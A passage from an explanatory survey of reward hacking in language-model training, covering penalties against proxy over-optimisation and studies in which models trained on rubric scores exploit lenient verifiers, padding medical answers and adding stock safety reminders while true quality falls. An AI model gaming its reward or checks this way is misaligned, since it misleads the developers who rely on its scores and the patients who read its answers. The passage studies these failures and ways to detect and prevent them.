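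However, the guarantee depends on r, and an estimate of r can easily miss the effect of rare outputs. A sample of 1,000 labelled reports would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no invented sources. The developer would then estimate the correlation as 1, set the penalty to zero and have no protection. The true correlation in this example is 0.985, so an overestimate of just 0.015 would be enough to remove the protection.

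The formula also does not guarantee that training will help. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy would improve both rewards but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. In such a case, the developer can avoid hacking by keeping the base policy.

The penalty was tested on language models, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength found for that method.

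| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. Results with the two penalties differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), though results with χ² varied less from run to run.

The form of the penalty matters more for tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each situation, because small changes in individual actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy in its actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. Training with a penalty on individual actions did not improve on the base policy in that simulation, but training with a χ² penalty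 on the situations reached did. Agents that use tools over many steps could have the same problem.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of this kind in its method for correcting a proxy. It proves that, under the method's assumptions, the best policy for the corrected proxy is never worse than the reference policy. This standard is much weaker than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, so it is easier to meet.

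### Choosing the shape of the score

Many scores rank outputs in the same order, so a developer can look for one that suits training. Wang and colleagues studied this choice for reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two scores reflects how reliably people prefer one output to the other.

A client can reliably prefer one report to another even when the difference between them is unimportant. Suppose two reports are identical except for a typing error on the first page of one. The client would choose the clean copy almost every time, so the formula gives it a much higher score, although the error hardly matters. This also limits how useful ARCANE's theorem can be for training, because the utilities that a scorer recovers from pairwise choices measure how consistently the client chooses and need not match the gambles the client would accept.

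Wang and colleagues begin by defining a good output as one that people would prefer to some reference output. The aim of training is then to produce what the original model would write if it wrote only good outputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each output should be proportional to its original probability times the probability that it is good. The ideal policy under a KL penalty has this form, with γ equal to 1, if the score is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means replacing the reward r(y) with

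u(y) = log σ( r(y) − r(reference) )

where σ is the logistic function. The new score rises almost in a straight line for outputs well below the reference and levels off above it.

Suppose people prefer one output to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. Training on the original rewards multiplies the second output's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. With the transformed rewards, the model therefore gains little from raising scores that are already very high, where the reward model is least likely to be reliable, and gains more from improving its weak outputs.

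The transformation also changes how scores for several qualities combine. Suppose one output beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their original rewards have the same sum. After the transformation, training favours the balanced output, because the sum is now the logarithm of the probability that an output is good in both respects, and that probability is 1.8 times as high for the balanced output. This assumes that people's judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given output. The effect resembles a veto in a rubric, since an output that almost certainly fails on one quality can't make up for it on another.

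Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful, harmless or both. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the original model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. When they trained for both qualities, the transformed rewards gave better results than the original ones at every level of KL divergence, and quality declined at high levels with the original rewards. Two other models judged the outputs, but one had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

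The transformation cannot correct a wrong order. If a report with invented sources scores above one with real sources, the transformation only reduces how strongly training favors the first. It also does not carry over directly to a rubric score, because a weighted sum of criteria is not a logarithm of odds and has no reference output. A developer who wants to train on a rubric score would first have to learn from the stakeholder how much a step from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth compared with a step from 0.8 to 0.9.

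## Rubric-based training in medicine and science: rising scores, falling quality

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (published by Scale AI in May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained language models on rubric scores and checked how much of the gain was real. They distinguish two ways a score can rise without the answers improving. The verifier may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something that matters.

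### Two verifiers and a panel

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was trained on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. The model generated 16 answers to each question, and a verifier marked each criterion as met or not met. An answer's reward was the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. The training algorithm, GRPO, is closely related to GSPO, which trains ARCANE's manager.

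The four main runs covered each combination of two subjects and two verifiers. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. The table compares each verifier with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

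| Verifier | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

### Credit for what is absent

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the current model answer 300 test questions. They looked at the criteria that the training verifier credited then but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

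Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, and two of them reject the third. The exploitation rate is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30 per cent. The third criterion doesn't count as exploited because one member accepted it, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
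|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of the model's apparent improvement was therefore credit that the panel would not have given. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. Their rates also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

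The exploitation rate can rise even if the model is not getting better at exploiting the verifier. The model writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some mistaken credits come and go by chance. Suppose these amount to 40 points of weight at every checkpoint. If the model also gains 60 points of real credit early in training but only 20 later, the exploitation rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent, although mistaken credits are no more common than before.

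The rewards are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising until the end, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model still met more of the rubric than it had before training, but the panel's reward showed no gain from the later training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three types. One medical criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers in the table show how a verifier could make each type of mistake on this criterion.

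| Type of error | Share of cases | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, with no mention of dilution |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, with no explanation |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Blood volume changes in pregnancy |

The grading instructions required the verifier to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so the first type of mistake breaks an explicit rule. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many mistaken credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. GPT-5.4 described each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types.

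The loss also showed up on HealthBench, which has doctor-written rubrics and questions that were not used in training. With the weak verifier, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the model lost a quarter of its gain, but by their figures it lost about a fifth. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

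In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced verifier faults and showed more directly that such faults can cause these losses. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores for HealthBench questions and, in some runs, added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a particular irrelevant feature.

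| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric score alone | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Training with the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than at the start. A bonus this large is an extreme fault, but the runs differed only in the bonus, so the comparison isolates its effect. A fault does no harm if the model never learns to exploit it, as happened in two of the eight combinations of bonus and data set that Wang and colleagues tried. The model tended to learn a rewarded feature sooner if it was already more common in good answers, because ordinary training then made the feature more frequent along with good answers.

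### A signal for when to stop

The training reward gives no warning of these losses, and a panel of three frontier models is expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training. They show the model a question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. Then they calculate how probable the same model would find each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

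gap = average log p(answer | question) − average log p(answer | question, rubric)

Both averages are per token. Suppose the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, so the gap is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means that the model writes much the same answers whether or not it can see the rubric. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's output distributions with and without the rubric.

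Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will usually be highly correlated, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked, at its closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 per cent of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for stopping at the training reward's peak. The gain in quality is modest, but a developer would also save the cost of the useless training.

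The signal makes sense only if the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. On the medical questions, the untrained model's answers earned a panel reward of 0.75 when it could see the criteria. In the weak-verifier run, the trained model never exceeded 0.38 without them. Showing a model the criteria, as ARCANE does with its workers, therefore raised its rubric score far more than that training did. But the gap measures only how close the model has come to satisfying the rubric without seeing it, so it can't show whether satisfying the rubric has made the answers worse.

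### What the rubric leaves out

To check for that problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final model from the medical run that used the strong verifier. The three panel models judged the two models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the final model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

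The published counts, which leave out ties, give slightly different figures of 86 and 82 per cent. On 304 of 432 questions, most judges chose the trained model when they used the rubric and the original when they did not. Measured against the verdicts given without it, the rubric's pairwise accuracy was 27.8 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

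| Dimension | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality also fell in the other three runs. With the weak verifier, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. The strong verifier reduced the drop in science to 0.31 points.

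Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much weight to what an answer should contain. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Criteria that require something to be present had 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or other unwanted content had 8.6 per cent.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained model |
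|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to state | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety advice to include | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style to adopt | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Errors and other faults to avoid | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety advice, such as a reminder to consult a doctor, has only a twelfth of the weight but accounts for more than a fifth of the rise in score. A model can add the same reminder to every answer, whether or not the patient needs it. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than the ways it could mislead. Even doctors' rubrics favour content to include over content to avoid, though less heavily. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, used HealthBench's rubrics for 3,474 questions and counted 28,962 criteria for content to show and 12,218 for content to avoid.

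The trained model's answers were also nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters against 2,086. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the criteria for inclusion tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53). They also contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more of the criteria for avoiding faults did not tend to be longer.

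### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of optimising a proxy that omits some of what a person values. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and an optimiser keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

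One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owner cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of these four amounts. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The owner finds diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the system is set to maximise revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four amounts reach 5 and utility rises to 20. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the system ends with both at zero and with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

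Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could take a little more from that attribute and spend it on one that counts. Their main theorem states when this must be ruinous. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
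- Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Then, if a continuous proxy rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one, optimising it eventually brings true utility to or below any chosen level u, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far it must be able to fall depends on u.

The proof picks the state with the highest proxy value among those with a utility of at least u. Such a state exists because the set of those states is compact. From there, the optimiser can still raise the proxy by taking from the omitted attribute. It will therefore exceed that state's proxy value, and from then on utility must be below u.

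Under the first condition, going to an extreme in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if resource use and benefits add up across attributes, each extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources keeps shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows. It fails if attributes are perfect substitutes. For example, if a website could always trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and its owner valued them equally, a system that pursued revenue alone would do no harm. By the theorem's converse, if the first condition fails, an optimiser can pursue some incomplete proxy without permanently driving utility down.

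The medical results follow a similar pattern. The proxy scored answers mainly on what they included, and the ratings for conciseness and relevance fell the most. But the theorem's conditions hold only loosely here. Training stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, a small KL penalty constrained the model, and ratings cannot go below 1. The rubrics also gave faults a small weight instead of omitting them.

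A small weight may not help much. If the website's proxy gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two, the state that scored highest on the proxy would have a true utility of 15.5, which is better than 14.1 but still below the starting value of 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more encouraging result. A small increase in the proxy raises true utility too, provided that the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources and the optimiser wastes none of those resources. This helps explain how a list of things to include can be a good guide for answers that leave out a great deal but a poor one for answers that already cover the question.

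### How far to trust the evidence

The panel that detected these failures consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its judgments with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments in each subject. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

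But the strong verifier scored about 80 in both subjects, the same as the panel. So when all three panel members reject a credit that the strong verifier gave, it is unclear whether an expert would agree with the panel or the verifier, and some of the 15 to 28 per cent may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence against the weak verifier is stronger, because it agreed less with both the experts and the panel. However, the experts judged answers from GPT-4 models, and the errors could differ on answers from a model trained to maximize a verifier's score.

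No expert checked the ratings that the judges gave without a rubric. The second failure therefore has weaker support than the first, even though all three judges independently preferred the original model.

Each combination of subject and verifier also had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues' margins of error reflect the choice of test questions, so they don't show how much a repeated run would differ. Results were similar in two subjects and at three model sizes, so the first failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

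Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation for the second failure is correlational, since they never trained a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria. They also ran the comparison on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by only 0.24, and describe the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain why judges with those rubrics were less favourable to the trained model, but not why judges without a rubric saw a smaller decline, because the model's training was the same. The smaller decline may be partly because the trained model's answers grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length.

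Training on rubrics can also shorten answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that training on rubric scores for health questions cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, or to 425 when people wrote the rubrics. The increase in length that Mahmoud and colleagues saw must therefore depend on the rubrics, verifier or training method.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, comes closer to testing the suspected cause. It trained two models on the same medical rubrics. One received no credit for a criterion whether it omitted the content or got it wrong, while the other lost a point for getting it wrong. The penalty raised the average score on six medical benchmarks from 49.26 to 51.51. This suggests that failing to penalise errors does some harm, but each version was trained only once, and half the gain came from one benchmark. Most of the benchmarks also test knowledge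 with set answers, so they cannot show whether the model's prose had become bloated.

### Do judges without a rubric undervalue completeness?

The second failure counts as a failure only if the judges without a rubric come closer to what a patient or doctor would want. Their instructions give some reason to think they may have been too hard on long answers. The judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On the scale for factual correctness, one or two errors earned a 5 and three or four earned a 3.

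A long answer can lose points on that scale even if its claims are as reliable as those in a short one. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 has three and gets a 3. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that met more of the rubric's criteria for what to include had more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the rubric score. The lower ratings for correctness may therefore partly reflect the number of claims. The number of errors still matters to a patient who might act on any of the claims, though a doctor who can spot the errors might prefer the fuller answer.

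One reason to take the verdict seriously is that the judges preferred the shorter answer, whereas language-model judges usually favour long ones. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) cites this bias as one reason why training on rubrics tends to lengthen outputs. Here, however, the judges' instructions encouraged them to go against it.

Goel and colleagues provide human evidence from a different task. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, and 25 machine-learning specialists compared its plans with those of the original model. The specialists preferred the trained model's plans in 70 per cent of comparisons. They favoured them in 77 per cent for meeting the stated requirements, but in only 44 per cent for clarity and 36 per cent for feasibility. As in medicine, the outputs became more thorough and more complicated, but here people still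 preferred them overall.

The training differed in ways that probably helped. It penalized plans over 750 words. A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also had no overlooked flaws, excessive costs or other general faults, so criteria about what a plan should include also checked quality. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 because a stronger grader's scores stopped keeping pace with the training score at around step 120.

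Whether the medical model improved depends on how much of a burden longer answers are to the reader. HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark for clinicians' questions, deducts 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), this adjustment reverses the order of two leading models. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment but trails 57.8 to 59.1 after it.

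On the ordinary HealthBench questions, training with the strong verifier raised the medical model's score by 9.6 points and lengthened its answers by 1,377 characters. HealthBench Professional's length penalty would subtract 4.0 points for the extra length, so the trained model would still be better. The same report uses a higher penalty of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters for HealthBench's hardest questions, which would subtract 10.8 points and erase the gain. Neither penalty was meant for these answers, but both are within the range that evaluators use.

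Answers can also be too short. When *MDIA* (2026), a system of several cooperating models, was tested on HealthBench Professional, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out required content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. In Mahmoud and colleagues' main comparison, the untrained model's answers averaged only 2,086 characters, so some extra length might well have been useful. Nearly tripling the length is harder to justify, and the ratings for conciseness and relevance suggest that much of the added text was padding.

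### Ranking a fixed pool without training

A client who uses a rubric only to rank finished reports faces some of the same problems. The weak verifier already made mistakes on the untrained model's answers. Ranking a fixed pool cannot make such mistakes more common, but reports that benefit from them will still rank higher than they should.

A rubric with missing criteria can misrank reports even when no model is trained on it. If it rewards ten facts but has no criterion for padding, a padded report with nine of them will outrank a concise one with eight. How often this happens depends on how much the reports differ in qualities the rubric ignores. If they are all about the same length, the number of facts may be a fair guide.

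*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports almost no correlation between length and HealthBench score, at most 0.08 in either direction, for models whose average answers ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters. However, this correlation compares answers to different questions. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that such comparisons can hide a relation that holds among answers to the same question, because hard questions can lead to both lower scores and more errors. A client choosing among eight reports on one warehouse needs the correlation among answers to the same question.

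The size of the losses doesn't carry over to choosing the best of eight outputs from the original model. The judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent of questions because training had produced a kind of answer that the original model rarely wrote. Choosing among eight outputs can only pick a kind of answer that the original model already writes fairly often. The rise in the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap both describe changes during training, so they have no counterpart in a fixed pool of outputs.

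ARCANE's pools are an intermediate case, because its workers read the rubric before they write. The untrained medical model tripled its rubric score just by seeing the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues scored those answers only against the rubric, so we don't know whether they also became longer and less accurate. If they did, a pool written to the rubric could have much the same faults as the outputs of a model trained on it, and the rubric score would not reveal them.

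## Changes to rubrics and training that were tested against over-optimisation

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical and science models on existing rubrics without changing them. Other researchers have changed the rubric, or how training uses it, to prevent or delay the fall in quality.

### Telling strong answers apart

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest scores do most of the damage in training, as they do in best-of-N selection. They assume ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β, and they measure true utility by an output's percentile among the original model's outputs. The trained model's average utility is then

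∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) )

where q(u) is the true percentile of the output at score percentile u. With β at 0.1, the KL divergence is about 1.3, the same as for best-of-9 selection, and 63 per cent of the trained model's outputs come from what was the top tenth by score.

A rubric that orders the top half of outputs correctly but reverses the bottom half has a pairwise accuracy of 75 per cent, and so does one that reverses the top half but orders the bottom half correctly. Training on the first gives an average percentile of 0.898, against 0.900 for a perfect rubric, while training on the second gives 0.595.

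The theorem assumes that equally good outputs always get the same score, but this fails if a rubric rewards length. The formula still holds without that assumption if q(u) is an average, like Q(u) in best-of-N selection. The theorem also assumes there are no ties, which rubrics often produce.

One method revises the rubric to rank the best answers more accurately. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the question alone. A verifier scores a set of answers from stronger models, and GPT-4.1 revises the rubric to separate the two highest scorers. The process repeats with the new top two. In one example, two answers about a blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 added criteria, including one for urgent imaging, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27. GPT-4.1's instructions do not specify which answer is better, so the new criteria could rank the worse answer higher.

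Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with several versions of the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from 16 models. The last two columns show how often the rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's judgements on pairs of stronger and weaker answers, counting ties as wrong.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs |
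|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Pairs of great answers helped more than pairs of good ones, as the theory predicts. But the varied pairs produced the best model despite slightly lower accuracy on stronger answers, so that accuracy cannot fully explain the results. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, which therefore measure how well the model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria.

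In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Using the varied pairs greatly delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

### Rewarding different criteria at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step and uses the full rubric only for evaluation. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, because the training algorithm compares the answers with one another.

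Suppose one answer leads another by four points, and dropout removes each criterion independently with a probability of one half. If the lead comes from a single criterion, it falls to zero half the time. If it comes from four criteria worth a point each, it falls to zero only one time in 16. The lead averages two points in both cases, but its standard deviation is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this extra noise makes a model slower to learn tricks that depend on one criterion, though they offer this only as an intuition. Dropout still rewards such tricks on average, and it cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

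The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to train Qwen3 models. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest, 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
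|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but barely changed the peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, about a quarter less. A developer who could recognise the peak would do better to stop there, even without dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot afford the stronger judge and may train for too long.

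The smaller gains in medicine could be noise. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run of the same method scored 23.1. The gains of six or seven points in science are harder to explain as noise, though each comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. One rubric, about the age at which children suffer a common elbow injury, has 16 criteria that fall into five groups of similar requirements. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout removes the whole group half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the medical model with repeated runs, but in that model's other pair of runs ordinary dropout was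 1.1 points ahead.

Other methods add criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) do this by comparing the current model's answers with reference answers. Unlike dropout, this can fill a gap in the rubric. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Armor* that such methods adapt only to behaviour the model has already produced.

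### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. A language model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task. If the verifier passes the answer, the same model checks, without access to the rubric, whether the fault is real and serious. If so, it repairs the rubric. The repair is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a final review finds the valid criteria intact. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia can pass a rubric that checks only the capital. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

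Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Average accuracy was 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one step, 74.0 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1 per cent for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the gain came from better criteria.

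In four of the nine sets, the better answer is the objectively correct one. A model can write a good rubric for such a question by solving the problem and putting the solution in the criteria, but it cannot work out what a client prefers in warehouse reports this way.

RubricArmor also gave the best result in 13 of 15 training comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, though its lead was sometimes tiny. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, Qwen3-4B trained with RubricArmor had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.43 per cent, against 42.15 with a simple checklist and 39.95 before training.

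These results provide little evidence about over-optimisation because the training was short. Three passes over 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 take only about 47 updates, whereas Claude's score in the medical run without dropout did not start to fall until around step 240. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking as "indirect".

### Testing whether a criterion helps

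A rubric can also contain criteria that don't improve quality. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each proposed criterion on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. They add the criterion to the rubric only if a judge prefers the answer that meets it in both pairs.

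The second pair detects requirements that only look useful. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires two separate reasoning steps. Removing both steps from a two-step answer leaves it with no justification, so the criterion appears to help. But adding a second step to a good one-step answer doesn't improve it.

Reading a rubric was a poor way to spot a bad criterion. In one test, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40 per cent of the time when it read the rubrics, and 91 per cent of the time when it read answers written to satisfy each one. People might do better, but a client who approves a rubric after reading it may miss the same kind of fault.

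The most direct way to compare two rubrics is to train a model on each, which is expensive. *Rubrics on Trial* has a theorem on when a cheaper comparison gives the same result. For each rubric, take the original model's outputs that satisfy every criterion and average their quality. The rubric with the higher average also produces the better trained model under these conditions:

- The original model has some chance of satisfying every criterion.
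- The trained model always satisfies every criterion.
- Of all the models that always do so, the trained model is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

The closest such model discards the outputs that fail a criterion and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Its average quality therefore equals the average in the quick comparison.

The first condition is easy to meet in theory but helps little in practice. If an output has an independent 0.7 probability of meeting each criterion, about 3 per cent of outputs meet all ten criteria in a rubric of ten. Only one in 44,000 meets all 30 in a rubric of 30, the average number in the medical rubrics used to test dropout. Real training also falls short of the second condition. In the dropout experiments, the models earned only 92 to 98 per cent of the available reward late in training, even when scored by the training verifier. With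 30 equally weighted criteria, 98 per cent still means an average of 0.6 missed criteria per answer.

The third condition is the most demanding. In the earlier example, careful authors add an appendix to their warehouse reports. Suppose the 30 per cent of reports with an appendix have an average utility of 0.8 and the rest average 0.6, so that the overall average is 0.66. Keeping only the reports with an appendix raises the average to 0.8. But a model could also satisfy the criterion by attaching a useless appendix to every report, which would leave the average at 0.66. The third condition assumes that the model does not do this.

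The edited pairs are a better test here than the average in the theorem, because comparing a report before and after adding an appendix shows what the appendix contributes. However, they rely on a judge's verdict on single pairs instead of an average over many outputs.

On the same nine sets of answer pairs, the method raised accuracy from 71.1 to 79.2 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' method. In training, its advantage again depended on the model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 exceeded the next best method's by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.1 points for Qwen3-4B.

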